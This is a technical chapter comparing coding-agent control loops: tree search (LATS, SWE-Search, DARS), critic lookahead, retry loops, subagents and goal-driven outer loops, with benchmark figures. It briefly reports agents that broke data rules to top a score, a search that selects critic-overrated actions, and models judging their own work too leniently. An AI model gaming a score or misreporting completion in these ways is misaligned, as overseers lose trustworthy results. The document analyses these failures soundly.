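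A node is a state from which the search can continue. For a coding task, it consists of the conversation so far and the environment, meaning the files and anything else the agent's commands have changed. Branching means taking more than one action from the same node, and each action leads to a child node. A value estimate is a number for how promising a node looks, and it can come from tests, a model's rating or a trained scorer. Backtracking means leaving the current node and continuing from an earlier one. A ReAct agent can also undo a bad edit, but the edit and its error log stay in the conversation, whereas tree search can restore the earlier conversation too.

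### Monte Carlo tree search in four stages

Trying every alternative quickly becomes impossible, since three actions at each of ten steps give 59,049 paths. Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, decides where to spend a limited number of tries. It repeats four stages:

1. Selection: the search moves down from the root to a promising node.
2. Expansion: the model proposes one or more actions there, and the scaffold runs them to create child nodes.
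3. Simulation: the search estimates how a new child would turn out. A game program can play on to the end. A coding agent can continue to a finished patch, or a model can rate the unfinished one.
4. Backpropagation: the search adds the result to the average of the child and of every node above it.

In the selection stage, each child gets the score

mean value + c·√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the child and c is a constant. The first term favours children that have done well so far. The second favours children that the search has rarely tried, and it slowly grows for a child that the search keeps passing over.

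Suppose the parent is the point where the agent has just reproduced the profile-page bug. It has 10 visits, one from its own creation and nine from its two children. Child A rewrites the saving code and has 6 visits and a mean of 0.6. Child B looks at the cache and has 3 visits and a mean of 0.5. With c = 1, the scores are

A: 0.6 + √(ln 10 / 6) ≈ 1.22

B: 0.5 + √(ln 10 / 3) ≈ 1.38

The rule picks B, although A has the better average. If the next try below B scores 0.9, B's mean rises to (3 × 0.5 + 0.9)/4 = 0.6 and the rule picks B again. If it scores 0.1, B's mean falls to 0.4 and the search returns to A.

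If the same values are on a scale of 0 to 100 and c is unchanged, A scores 60.62 and B scores 50.88, so the rule picks A. If the two means stayed the same, the parent would need roughly 10¹³⁰ visits before the rule picked B again. The search has become greedy, and the cache bug stays hidden. Multiplying c by 100 as well would restore the original choice.

### LATS: search where the text is the whole state

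*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) adapted this algorithm to language-model agents in a system called LATS. LATS samples several actions at each node and runs them. The model then scores each new state based on the resulting observation, and LATS combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action. Like Reflexion, LATS also keeps notes on failed attempts.

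With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% of HumanEval. That was a record at the time, but Reflexion had reached 91% without tree search, a difference of about three problems. The gains were larger on tasks with many steps. On the WebShop shopping task with GPT-3.5, LATS's average score was 22.1 points higher than ReAct's.

LATS returns to an earlier step by pasting the earlier text back into the prompt. Zhou and colleagues present this as a reason tree search suits language models. It works for a short Python function because the text contains the whole state. In a repository, the pasted conversation might describe files that a later branch has changed.

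### Moatless Tools and SWE-Search

Moatless Tools, one of the 13 scaffolds in Rombaut's study, applies all four stages to whole repositories. A model scores each new node from −100 to +100, and the scaffold passes this reward up the tree. Moatless Tools holds file changes in memory instead of writing them to disk, so each branch has its own version of the code. When the search ends, a component called a discriminator picks one of the finished trajectories. Rombaut notes that a developer can switch between this search and a plain loop by changing the configuration.

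In *SWE-Search*, Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024) tested a search built on an adapted version of Moatless Tools. Their value agent is a model that reads the trajectory so far and returns a score and a written explanation. When the search returns the coding agent to the parent node, the coding agent reads this explanation. Without such feedback, it often repeated almost the same action, which would make a second branch nearly useless.

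In one run on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the agent edited the code, saw the tests pass and finished. The value agent gave this a low reward because the tests seemed to miss some cases. On the second try from the parent node, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then fixed the issue.

At first, the value agent gave low rewards even to searches that had found the right file, because it misinterpreted their purpose. Separate prompts for searching, planning and editing improved the ratings.

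SWE-Search also changes the selection rule by adding a bonus for nodes near the root and a penalty that grows with depth. Its appendix lists c = 1.41, a common choice for rewards between 0 and 1, but gives a reward range of −100 to 100. In the example above, the exploration term would then add about 0.9 points to A and 1.2 to B, far too little to close a ten-point gap. The depth terms wouldn't close it either, because they are the same for two children of one parent. SWE-Search may still explore because its default settings include other bonuses, such as 20 points for certain highly rated nodes, but the standard exploration term would contribute little.

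The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Lite issues solved.

| Model | Same agent without search | SWE-Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6 | 17.7 |

The average gain is about five points, which is a relative improvement of about 30% when divided by the old score, as is usual. Antoniades and colleagues report 23% because they divide each gain by the new score.

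The search could run for up to 100 iterations, while the baseline was a single run of the agent, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. SWE-Search also sometimes found a correct patch but selected an incorrect one. When the search had found at least one correct patch, selecting by average rating chose a correct one 73% of the time. The discriminator, in which several model instances debate up to five candidates, raised this to 84%.

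### DARS-Agent: branching only at edits and submissions

*DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the computation needed for search by branching at fewer points. The agent first completes a whole attempt. The search then returns to the earliest step where the agent created a file, appended to one, edited one or submitted its patch. Searching and reading steps don't branch. The model sees what happened after its first choice and proposes alternatives, and a separate model call, the critic, picks one. Limits on each type of branch keep the tree from growing exponentially.

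In DARS-Agent, the critic compares the alternatives at one branch point. There are no numeric rewards or backpropagation, so later results don't change how the search treats earlier nodes. In the profile-page example, the critic might well prefer rewriting the saving code again to checking the cache, and past failures would count against that choice only through the text the model reads.

The search seems to work better when the model can read the complete earlier attempt. On 20 issues, it found a correct patch for ten when the model could read the whole attempt, and for five when it could read only the next five steps. Twenty issues are too few to say how large the effect is.

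After the search, a reviewer model chooses one patch. The table shows results on SWE-bench Lite with DeepSeek R1 as the reviewer.

| Model | One run without search | Cost per issue | With search | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.7% | $0.06 | 28.3% | $0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.7% | $0.58 | 33.0% | $9.85 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | $0.80 | 37.0% | $7.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | $1.61 | 47.0% | $12.24 |

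These gains are much larger than SWE-Search's, but they depend heavily on the reviewer that chooses the final patch. With Claude, the search produced about ten patches per issue, and at least one was correct for 55% of issues. Choosing among these patches, DeepSeek R1 solved 47.0% of issues and a much smaller 7B reviewer solved 35.7%. The 7B reviewer's result was three percentage points better than a single run, but the search cost 7.6 times as much.

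Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that SWE-Search costs 14 times as much as a single run with GPT-4o, and that their own method costs 7.6 times as much. Their dollar figures for GPT-4o give a factor of 9.9, so the advantage is probably smaller than this.

All of these scores are now mainly of historical interest, given how much better newer models do in a single attempt.

### Saving and restoring the environment

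To continue from an earlier node, the scaffold has to bring back the environment as it was. Each system does this differently.

| Method | Used by | What it restores | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste earlier text | LATS | The conversation | Ignores files and processes |
| Keep edits in memory | Moatless Tools | File changes | Tests need a real copy of the files |
| Check out a git commit | SWE-Search | Committed files | Misses installed packages, databases and running programs |
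| Reset and replay | DARS-Agent | Anything the same commands can recreate | Slow, and the result may differ |

SWE-Search avoids part of this problem by running tests in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files. Before each test run, it resets the container and applies the branch's patch. This is enough when only the patch matters, as on SWE-bench, but it wouldn't restore a server the agent had started or a database table it had filled.

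DARS-Agent resets its container at each branch point and reruns every earlier command. This requires no new model calls, but it can take a long time. If the first 35 steps include two test runs of three minutes each, ten branches from step 35 add an hour of repeated tests.

Replaying commands may not restore the same state. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) points out that a command's effect can depend on the current time, an external service or the order in which processes run. An install command might fetch a newer version of a package the second time, and the model would then continue from a conversation that no longer matches the environment.

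Saving the whole container, including its running programs, would avoid replay. Docker supports this through a tool called CRIU, but Zainullina and colleagues consider it too unreliable for coding agents because it isn't guaranteed to preserve shared memory or the communication channels between programs. Restored background processes may also get new identifiers and lose the link to the process that started them.

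They suggest making replay safer by banning background processes, limiting access to things like the clock, and checking whether the replayed state differs from the original. Their experiments never return to earlier states.

### Looking ahead without going back

Zainullina and colleagues combined one-step lookahead with selection among complete attempts. In one-step lookahead, the model proposes several next actions, and a trained critic estimates how likely each is to lead to a solved task. The scaffold runs only the highest-rated action, so it never has to undo the others. The scaffold also runs several complete attempts, and the same critic picks one, as in a retry loop.

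The critic is a 70B model trained on 80,000 trajectories from a coding agent. The table shows the percentage of 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks solved with the SWE-agent scaffold.

| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Lookahead with four candidate actions | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Choice among five attempts | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Both | 40.0 | 40.0 |

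The Qwen model reached 40.8% on the full set of 500 tasks with eight candidate actions per step and 15 attempts. Lookahead adds fairly little computation for the coding model because the long input stays the same and only the number of short outputs grows, but the critic also has to process the trajectory.

The critic was also the main limit. Using more than eight candidate actions did not help further. Lookahead raised the critic's average estimates for runs that later failed, which Zainullina and colleagues call value hacking. A search that always picks the highest estimate tends to pick actions that the critic overrates, and a larger set of candidates contains more of these actions.

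Lookahead became less useful as the number of complete attempts grew. Zainullina and colleagues suggest that the two methods might find the same solutions given enough computation. Someone who can already run many attempts may therefore gain little from guiding each one.

### Is it the tree or the extra attempts?

A tree search that produces ten patches should beat a single run even if the branching doesn't help. A fair test compares the search with independent attempts that use the same budget and the same judge.

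Oota and colleagues ran such a control for the "search" mode in their study of planning. In this mode, the model writes up to four plans, the scaffold carries out each one separately, and a judge picks the best trajectory. The scaffold tried an average of 3.35 plans per task. The control was three independent ReAct runs with the same judge. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Model | One ReAct run | Three ReAct runs and judge | Search |
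|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 30.4 | 29.6 |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 52.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 66.4 | 79.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 38.6 | 57.7 |

On coding tasks, repeated ReAct runs match the whole gain from tree search. They score about one point higher, but these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, so the two methods are effectively tied.

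Search does have a real advantage on the household and website tasks. For DeepSeek on ALFWorld, even always picking the best of the three ReAct runs would have solved only 60.0% of tasks, so search must have produced better attempts, not just more of them. ALFWorld hides objects in unknown places, and different plans might send the agent to different rooms, while three ReAct runs may all start in the same one.

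In this control on SWE-bench, deliberately varying the plans worked no better than the ordinary variation between runs. This result doesn't settle whether tree search helps, because the plans all start from the beginning and share no steps.

The PAUSE experiment from the previous section came closer to real branching by rewinding failed runs to just before their first edit, but few of them then succeeded. DARS-Agent also branches at edits and did much better, but it wasn't limited to tasks the agent had already failed, and it could show the model what had gone wrong. A direct test of branching would compare DARS-Agent with independent attempts of equal total cost, using the same model and reviewer.

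### Machine-learning engineering: tasks with an automatic score

Tree search suits some tasks, such as machine-learning engineering, better than it suits bug fixing. In machine-learning engineering, an agent writes a program that trains a model. The model's accuracy on held-out data is the program's score, so the search uses a measured value instead of a guess. Each node can be a complete program stored with its score, so returning to it often takes little more than opening an old file. The search can improve the best program so far, or go back to an earlier one when the improvements stop.

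An automatic score still has to measure the right thing. In the flight-delay experiment from the previous section, the highest scores came from agents that had broken the data rules. Tree search could make this worse. If a program in one branch trains on the evaluation data, backpropagation raises the value of every node above it, and the search explores that branch more. Every program derived from it may have the same fault.

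A program can also score well by chance, without cheating. Suppose 100 programs all have a true score of 0.740, and random error typically shifts each measurement by 0.005. The highest measured score will be about 0.753, so a search that always builds on the top-scoring program will partly be selecting for random error. Scoring the final choice on data the search never used gives a fairer estimate.

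### Why production agents rarely search

Of the 13 scaffolds Rombaut examined, only Moatless Tools and DARS-Agent search a tree, and both come from benchmark research. Moatless Tools had about 600 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, and DARS-Agent had about 70. Cline, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which run plain ReAct loops, each had between 60,000 and 135,000.

The clearest obstacle is that some actions are permanent. An agent on a developer's machine might push a commit, send a message or delete rows from a live database, and restoring the files reverses none of this. A scaffold could allow only reversible actions during the search and hold back the rest until it has chosen a branch. That would work well for a bug fix inside a container but badly for a deployment, where the agent learns whether a step was right only by carrying it out. One-step lookahead avoids side effects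 from rejected actions, but the critic has to judge each action before its result is available.

Value estimates are also least reliable early in a run, when mistakes waste the most work. After five steps, an agent has usually read some code and changed nothing, so there is no patch to test. Zainullina and colleagues found that their critic separated successful runs from failing ones only slightly at the start and better as the runs went on. DARS-Agent addresses this by finishing an attempt before branching, so that the model has a complete result to learn from. The drawback is that the agent follows every wrong diagnosis to its end at least once.

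Paying 7.6 times as much for 14 more points may be worthwhile for a serious bug, and Antoniades and colleagues suggest reserving search for problems such as critical security vulnerabilities. Search makes less sense for routine edits that a current model usually gets right the first time.

Waiting time may matter even more to a developer using the agent interactively. Five independent attempts can run in parallel and take about as long as the slowest one. Tree search needs the results of earlier branches to choose the next, so much of its work happens in sequence. A retry loop is also much easier to build, because it needs only a clean copy of the repository for each attempt. Developers have little reason to build tree search instead until it outperforms a retry loop at equal cost on real repositories.

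## How real coding agents combine these loops

Few coding agents rely on a single loop. Rombaut found that 11 of the 13 scaffolds combine several of the five primitives. The other two, Agentless (a fixed pipeline) and mini-SWE-agent (a bare ReAct loop), come closest to using only one. Barbaste and colleagues have since adopted this way of describing loops.

A label such as "ReAct agent" leaves out most of an agent's design. SWE-agent and Codex CLI both run a ReAct loop, but SWE-agent can also repeat the whole run and have a reviewer pick a result, while Codex can block edits during planning and start other agents to help. The label also depends on the level of detail. AutoCodeRover runs in fixed phases, but its search phase is a loop. Rombaut points out that a study comparing "ReAct agents" with "pipeline agents" would mix up the effects of the loop, the tools and context handling.

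### Thirteen agents and five primitives

The table below shows which primitives each agent has. It is reconstructed from Rombaut's descriptions, because neither the paper nor its appendices include such a list, and it adds the plan modes that Barbaste and colleagues found in later versions of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. "Code" means the scaffold runs the loop. "Model" means the loop happens only if the model chooses to perform it. An asterisk marks an interpretation not stated outright in either study.

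| Agent | ReAct | Generate-test-repair | Plan-execute | Retry | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | – | Code | Code* | – | – |
| Agentless | – | – | Code* | Code* | – |
| AutoCodeRover | Code* | – | Code* | Code | – |
| Prometheus | Code | Code* | Code* | Code* | – |
| SWE-agent | Code | Model* | – | Code | – |
| OpenHands | Code | Model* | – | – | – |
| mini-SWE-agent | Code | Model* | – | – | – |
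| Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Code | Model* | Code | – | – |
| Cline | Code | Model* | Code and model* | – | – |
| OpenCode | Code | Model* | Code* | – | – |
| Moatless Tools | Code | Model* | – | – | Code |
| DARS-Agent | Code | Model* | – | – | Code |

Here, fixed phases count as plan-execute, and Agentless's process of generating 40 patches and voting on them counts as retry. Some loops are optional, such as Aider's architect mode and SWE-agent's RetryAgent.

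The exact count of 11 depends on what counts as a loop primitive, but the general finding holds under either definition below. OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent have identical rows, yet Rombaut treats only mini-SWE-agent as a single-loop agent. In both, the model can run tests through the shell and fix what fails. If that counts as a second primitive, all 13 agents combine several primitives. If only loops in code count, 11 agents do, and the exceptions are OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. Agentless is not an exception because it has both phases and sampling.

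Only Aider and Prometheus seem to have code that enforces a repair loop. For the other agents that can run tests, Rombaut describes nothing that requires the model to run them.

### Who decides the next step

Rombaut also classifies the agents by loop driver, meaning who decides what happens next:

- The user drives Aider. The model never searches the repository or opens a file that the user hasn't supplied.
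- The scaffold drives Agentless and AutoCodeRover. Code fixes the order of the phases, and the model makes decisions within each one.
- The model drives nine agents: SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode, Moatless Tools and DARS-Agent.
- Prometheus is a hybrid. The model chooses tools within each stage, and code controls the moves between stages.

Rombaut considers this arguably the most fundamental difference between agents, mainly because it determines who has to find the faulty code. For the Django username bug, an Aider user adds the validators' file to the conversation, and a wrong choice is the user's mistake. In a model-driven agent such as OpenHands, the model has to find that file. The same model might therefore do well in Aider and badly in OpenHands, even if it could write the fix equally well in either.

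Whether the model or the agent's code drives the loop also tends to go with other design choices, such as how the agent finds relevant files. Eight of the nine model-driven agents give the model general search tools such as `grep` and let it navigate the code itself. The ninth, Moatless Tools, provides a searchable index of the code. Agents whose code controls more of the sequence prepare more in advance. Aider, for example, ranks files with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for web pages, and gives a 50-fold boost to files already in the conversation. The shape of the loop predicts these choices less reliably. DARS-Agent searches a tree and mini-SWE-agent runs a plain loop, but both leave navigation to the model.

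Rombaut based this argument on reading code and didn't measure the effect on results. The effect may also shrink as models get better at finding code. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, most failed runs had changed the right files, so having a user pick the files for the agent would have prevented few of those failures.

### Prometheus: ReAct loops inside a graph

Prometheus arranges its work as a graph. Each node does one job, such as writing a test that reproduces the bug, editing the code or checking the fix, and the connections determine which node runs next. Some nodes contain graphs of their own, and Rombaut counted at least four levels. The graph for issues contains one for bugs, which contains one for verified bugs, which contains one for collecting relevant code.

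Inside each node, the model runs a ReAct loop with only the tools for that job. The editing node has five file tools. The node that writes the reproducing test can only read files, and the node that checks the fix can only run commands. After the reproduction stage, the agent's code picks the next node based on a stored value that records whether the bug appeared, so the model can't skip ahead to editing even if it has produced a confident diagnosis.

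Each of these nodes also keeps its own conversation, and a reset node clears some of them when the graph goes back for another try. With the profile-page bug, a second try at the fix could then start without pages of reasoning about the saving code. This gives Prometheus one advantage of a retry loop within a single run.

Prometheus may end up with several candidate patches. To choose one, it sends the same prompt to its stronger model up to ten times and counts each reply as a vote. Voting stops once the lead is larger than the number of votes left, so a unanimous vote ends after six calls. The vote can't help if every candidate changes the saving code and none changes the cache.

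Prometheus also limits the number of steps in each graph, to 30 for the bug graph and 150 for the reproduction graph. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a task on which it failed to reproduce the bug because its attempts hit such a limit. A higher limit for the editing stage wouldn't have prevented this failure.

Prometheus also solved seven issues in SWE-bench Lite and eight in SWE-bench Verified that the other two agents didn't. The paper links this to the way Prometheus gathers context from the repository. However, the agents used different models, so the graph may not be the reason.

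### Moatless Tools: one step and two ways to drive it

Moatless Tools separates a single step from the loop around it. Its agent makes one model call, runs the resulting actions and stops. Either a plain loop or a tree search can then call it again, with no change to the agent's code. In simplified form:

```
step(state):
    actions = model(state.conversation)
    return state after running actions

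plain loop:
    repeat until finished:
        state = step(state)

tree search:
    repeat until finished or out of budget:
        node = choose a promising node
        child = step(copy of node.state)
        score child and update the nodes above it
```

The plain loop always continues from the latest state, while the tree search can also continue from an earlier one because each node has its own in-memory copy of the file changes.

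Most scaffolds don't have such a clean division. DARS-Agent adds tree search to SWE-agent through a modified copy of its agent file, which grew from 700 lines to 1,382. Later fixes to SWE-agent don't reach the copy automatically.

*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a library that puts five control strategies behind one interface. Each strategy has four functions, which set up the task, propose an action, take in the result and check whether to stop. ReAct and plan-execute run in the same driver. Retrying with notes from failed attempts needs its own driver, and backtracking works only if the environment can save snapshots.

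AgentTune's log also omits rejected branches and failed attempts. It records only the path that the search or retry loop finally accepted, so a long search would look like one straightforward run.

### Subagents

A subagent is a separate agent run that the main agent starts to do part of its task. For the profile-page bug, the main agent might start a subagent to find all the code that reads display names. The subagent usually begins with an empty conversation, runs its own ReAct loop and sends back a report.

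This can save a lot of tokens. In the earlier example, the fixed preamble was 1,000 tokens and each step added 1,000 more, so a 40-step run sends 820,000 input tokens. If the first 20 steps are searches and a subagent does them instead, the subagent sends 210,000 tokens. The main agent needs 21 steps, including the one that starts the subagent, and sends 231,000. The total is 441,000, a little over half of the original. However, the main agent receives only the subagent's report, so if the subagent overlooks the cache, the main agent may never find it.

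Five of Rombaut's 13 agents can explicitly start subagents, and they do it in different ways:

- Codex CLI gives the model tools to start a subagent, send it messages, wait for it and close it. At a maximum depth, the scaffold removes these tools so that subagents can't keep starting more.
- OpenCode offers a fixed set of specialists, such as one for planning and one for exploring. The model picks a specialist, but the scaffold decides which tools it has.
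- Gemini CLI gives each subagent a turn limit and a deadline. When the deadline passes, the subagent gets one last turn to report what it has found.
- OpenHands records the subagent's actions in the same event stream as the parent's.
- Cline has simpler tools for handing over a task.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) reports that an early version of OpenDev, an open-source agent, had separate classes of agent for planning, exploring code and generating web pages. This design failed when a subagent needed a mixture of abilities. OpenDev now uses one class for every agent and varies only the settings, such as the prompt, tools and model.

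### Claude Code: four layers in one product

Claude Code is a commercial product that layers several of these loops. Its core is a ReAct loop. The user can start in a plan mode, and the model can hand parts of the work to subagents. The `/goal` command adds an outer loop that starts another round of work when the previous one ends too early.

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes this outer loop. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass", and this starts a turn. A turn here is everything the agent does, often over many steps, until the model stops and hands back control. A small, fast model then reads the condition and the conversation and returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the main model receives the reason as guidance and starts a new turn.

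This is a generate-test-repair loop in which each "generate" stage is a whole ReAct run and the verifier is a model. The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what is in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. A condition about the profile page should require the agent to test the page and show the result in the conversation.

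If a subagent is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the evaluation. After 30 minutes, it can prompt the main model to check for stuck tasks, and it doubles the interval after the first check-in. If the session is idle, it can start a new turn for the check-in. Since version 2.1.246, it can make at most three of these idle check-ins per goal before the user sends another prompt. Earlier versions had no limit.

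### Counting the calls for one bug

Suppose a layered agent works on the profile-page bug. It makes up to three attempts, each starting from a clean copy of the repository and limited to 40 steps. A reviewer model reads each finished attempt.

In the first attempt, the agent rewrites the saving code, tests that the new name reaches the database and reports success. The reviewer rejects this because no test shows that the page displays the new name. In the second attempt, the agent tests the page, sees the test fail and spends its remaining steps changing the page template. The reviewer rejects that too. In the third attempt, the agent finds the cache, changes the code to clear the cached name whenever the name changes, and passes the page test. If every attempt uses all 40 steps, the three attempts and three reviews take 3 × 40 + 3 = 123 model calls.

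Adding one 20-step subagent per attempt raises the total to 183. Some scaffolds also make several calls per step. For example, OpenDev can run separate thinking and self-critique phases before each action, so 40 actions could take 120 calls even without subagents.

Limits at different layers multiply. Ten rounds of an outer loop, each with up to 100 steps and one evaluation, allow 1,010 calls. If every step could start one subagent with its own limit of 30 steps, the maximum would be 31,010. A normal run would use far fewer, but a developer who sets the three limits separately may not realise how many calls they allow together. A single budget for all layers would be easier to reason about.

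A step limit that is too low can also make retries useless. If the cache bug takes at least 50 steps to fix, an agent limited to 40 steps per attempt will fail however many attempts it gets. The failed reproduction in Prometheus was an example.

Some limits reset when a run resumes. In Hermes, according to Nous Research, resuming a paused goal sets its turn counter back to zero, so a goal with a limit of 20 turns could run for 60 if the user resumes it twice. In Claude Code, a user can write "or stop after 20 turns" into the condition, but this limit is only text. The main model reports its progress towards the limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the run has reached it.

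An outer loop can also cost much more if each round continues the old conversation instead of starting a new one. With the same token figures and no compaction, a single conversation of 120 steps sends about three times as many input tokens as three fresh attempts of 40 steps.

### The move to outer loops in 2026

In 2026, developers began using the term "loop engineering" for designing outer loops. Osmani's June post *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes it as building a system that prompts the agent in place of a person. The post quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who no longer prompts Claude directly and instead writes loops that do.

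Osmani describes an example loop that combines several layers. Every morning, a scheduled run reads the previous day's test failures, open issues and recent changes, and writes its findings to a file. For each problem worth fixing, one subagent drafts a fix in a separate copy of the repository and another reviews it. The loop then opens a pull request or leaves the problem in an inbox for Osmani. The next morning's run reads the file, which also records what earlier runs tried.

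A much simpler example is Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph" loop, which Tessl's *Loop Engineering* quotes as one line of shell script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code; done
```

Ralph is a script that repeatedly starts the agent with the same instructions until someone stops it. Each run begins with an empty conversation but keeps the files as the last run left them. Ralph falls between retry, which would also restore the files, and repair, which would keep the conversation. Restarting removes a misleading diagnosis from the context but leaves a wrong edit in the code.

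Outer loops have since become built-in features. Codex CLI added its own `/goal` command on 30 April 2026 and made it generally available on 21 May, according to *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop* and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describe features similar to Claude Code's, and Strands Agents' *goal loop* documents one for developers building their own agents. The table compares their designs.

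| Outer loop | Who judges whether the goal is met | What the next round starts with | What can stop it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph | Nobody | Empty conversation, current files | A person |
| Claude Code | A small second model | Same conversation and the evaluator's reason | No tool use for several turns, or an error the user must fix |
| OpenHands | A second model | Same conversation and a list of what is missing | Ten evaluations by default |
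| Codex CLI | The working model | Same conversation | The budget, a blocker, or a round without tool calls |
| Strands Agents | A model or a test function | Same conversation, unless the developer changes this | No limit on attempts or time by default |

The judge in OpenHands looks for evidence such as file contents and test output. It returns a score, a yes-or-no verdict and a description of what is missing. If the scaffold can't read the judge's reply, it treats the goal as unfinished. This wastes a round if the work was complete, but it avoids declaring success when the work is unfinished.

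Codex lets the working model mark the goal as complete itself, but the scaffold prompts it to compare the goal with concrete evidence first. Osmani prefers to separate the agent that writes code from the one that checks it, because a model tends to be too lenient with its own work. By that standard, the designs with a second model look better, although OpenHands' own example uses the same model for both jobs.

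Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified 50 published examples of these loops by hand. Half relied mainly on a deterministic check, such as whether a command succeeded. Another 20% relied mainly on a rule, such as a linter, 22% on a model as judge, and only one example on a person. In 74% of the examples, the developers named the ways the loop could end, which helps distinguish a finished task from one that is blocked or out of budget.

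These are published recipes, and Macedo didn't run them, so the figures don't measure how well the loops work or how people use them in practice. Macedo also doesn't count scheduled runs as a loop if the result of one run never affects the next, because the system is then only repeating a prompt.

Osmani promotes the idea but is somewhat sceptical of it. Token costs vary widely, and people still have to review the results. Separate copies of the repository let more agents work at once, but the reviewer has no more time to check their work.

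### Do the primitives combine freely?

Rombaut writes that the primitives "compose freely", but also calls it an open question whether every combination is equally feasible. Moatless Tools is good evidence that some parts can be interchangeable. According to its documentation, OpenHands's goal loop works with a critic, a model that scores and refines the work inside each run, without changes to either. But a combination can run without working well, and several kinds of conflict are easy to find.

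The most obvious problem is shared state. Osmani notes that files start to collide as soon as more than one agent works on a repository. Git worktrees solve this by giving each agent a separate working copy on its own branch, but they don't help if two agents' tests write to the same database. Tree search makes the problem harder, because going back to an earlier node means undoing whatever the subagents did after it.

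Compaction can interfere with an outer judge. If the agent runs the page test at step 30 and the scaffold later replaces the log with a summary, a judge that reads the shortened conversation has only the working model's claim that the test passed. OpenHands may avoid this because its compaction keeps the original events and its goal loop passes the event history to the judge. Claude Code clears the goal if the conversation is still too long after compaction, which ends the outer loop.

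Stop rules can also conflict. A ReAct loop in Codex or Claude Code ends when the model replies without a tool call, perhaps to ask the user a question. An outer loop could treat this as unfinished work and run the model again before the user answers. To limit this, Claude Code returns control to the user after several turns without tool use. Codex skips the next automatic round if the model made no tool call in the last one. It also doesn't start another round after planning alone, so a plan can wait for the user's response.

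Such effects are hard to measure because the parts of most scaffolds depend on each other. Fan and colleagues built their own agent partly so that they could change planning, tools and context handling independently.

*Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory* tested one combination directly.

*Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified with planning, with memory, with both and with neither, running each version three times. The agent with both solved about ten more of the 500 tasks than adding the separate gains would predict, a statistically significant difference of 2.1 percentage points (p = 0.011). Planning and memory each seem to have made the other more effective in this agent.

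*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) found the opposite pattern on question answering and school mathematics. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, the small Llama-3.1-8B model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten seeds. On mathematics, the same model got 43% of the answers right with its best combination, which had three components, and 24% with all five. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of components made almost no difference on HotpotQA.

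Liu calls this interference, but the components may not have interfered with each other. A formula that adds up a separate effect for each component explained 92% of the variation in the small model's HotpotQA scores, and including pairwise interactions made its predictions worse. Planning mostly lowered the score regardless of which other components were on. Planning and reflection were also prompt instructions, and runs lasted at most four steps, so the result is weak evidence about loops written in code. Neither experiment tested a retry or repair loop inside an outer loop with its own judge, though developers can already build this with OpenHands.

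## Does the loop or the model determine what an agent does?

Rombaut writes that scaffold code "increasingly determines how the agent behaves", including its mistakes and its use of tokens. A stronger version of this idea is that the loop matters more than the model. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The scaffold fixes what the model sees and what it can do.
2. With the same model, changing the scaffold changes the results greatly.
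3. With the same scaffold, changing the model changes the results less.

Even if all three are true, they are about scaffolds, and the loop is only one part of a scaffold. If an agent fails because its editing tool rejects the model's patches, we learn little about its loop. "Results" can also mean either the pass rate or behaviour, such as how much a run costs, how long it lasts, when it stops and how it fails. Two scaffolds can solve the same tasks but cost very different amounts to run.

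Rombaut considers the model's capability a larger confounder than scaffold design in comparisons of benchmark scores, and makes no claim in the source-code study about how scaffold design affects success.

### What the scaffold decides in advance

The code of these agents shows that the loop determines what a model can see and do. The same model gets no tools in Aider and 35 in SWE-agent. It reads the full history in mini-SWE-agent and a condensed one in OpenHands. In Agentless, it can't run commands.

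Within these limits, a model with a shell can search, edit and test in any order, or skip the tests. In the earlier experiment on agent-written tests, GPT-5.2 almost never created test files, while Kimi K2 Thinking almost always did. Both ran in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so the difference came from the models.

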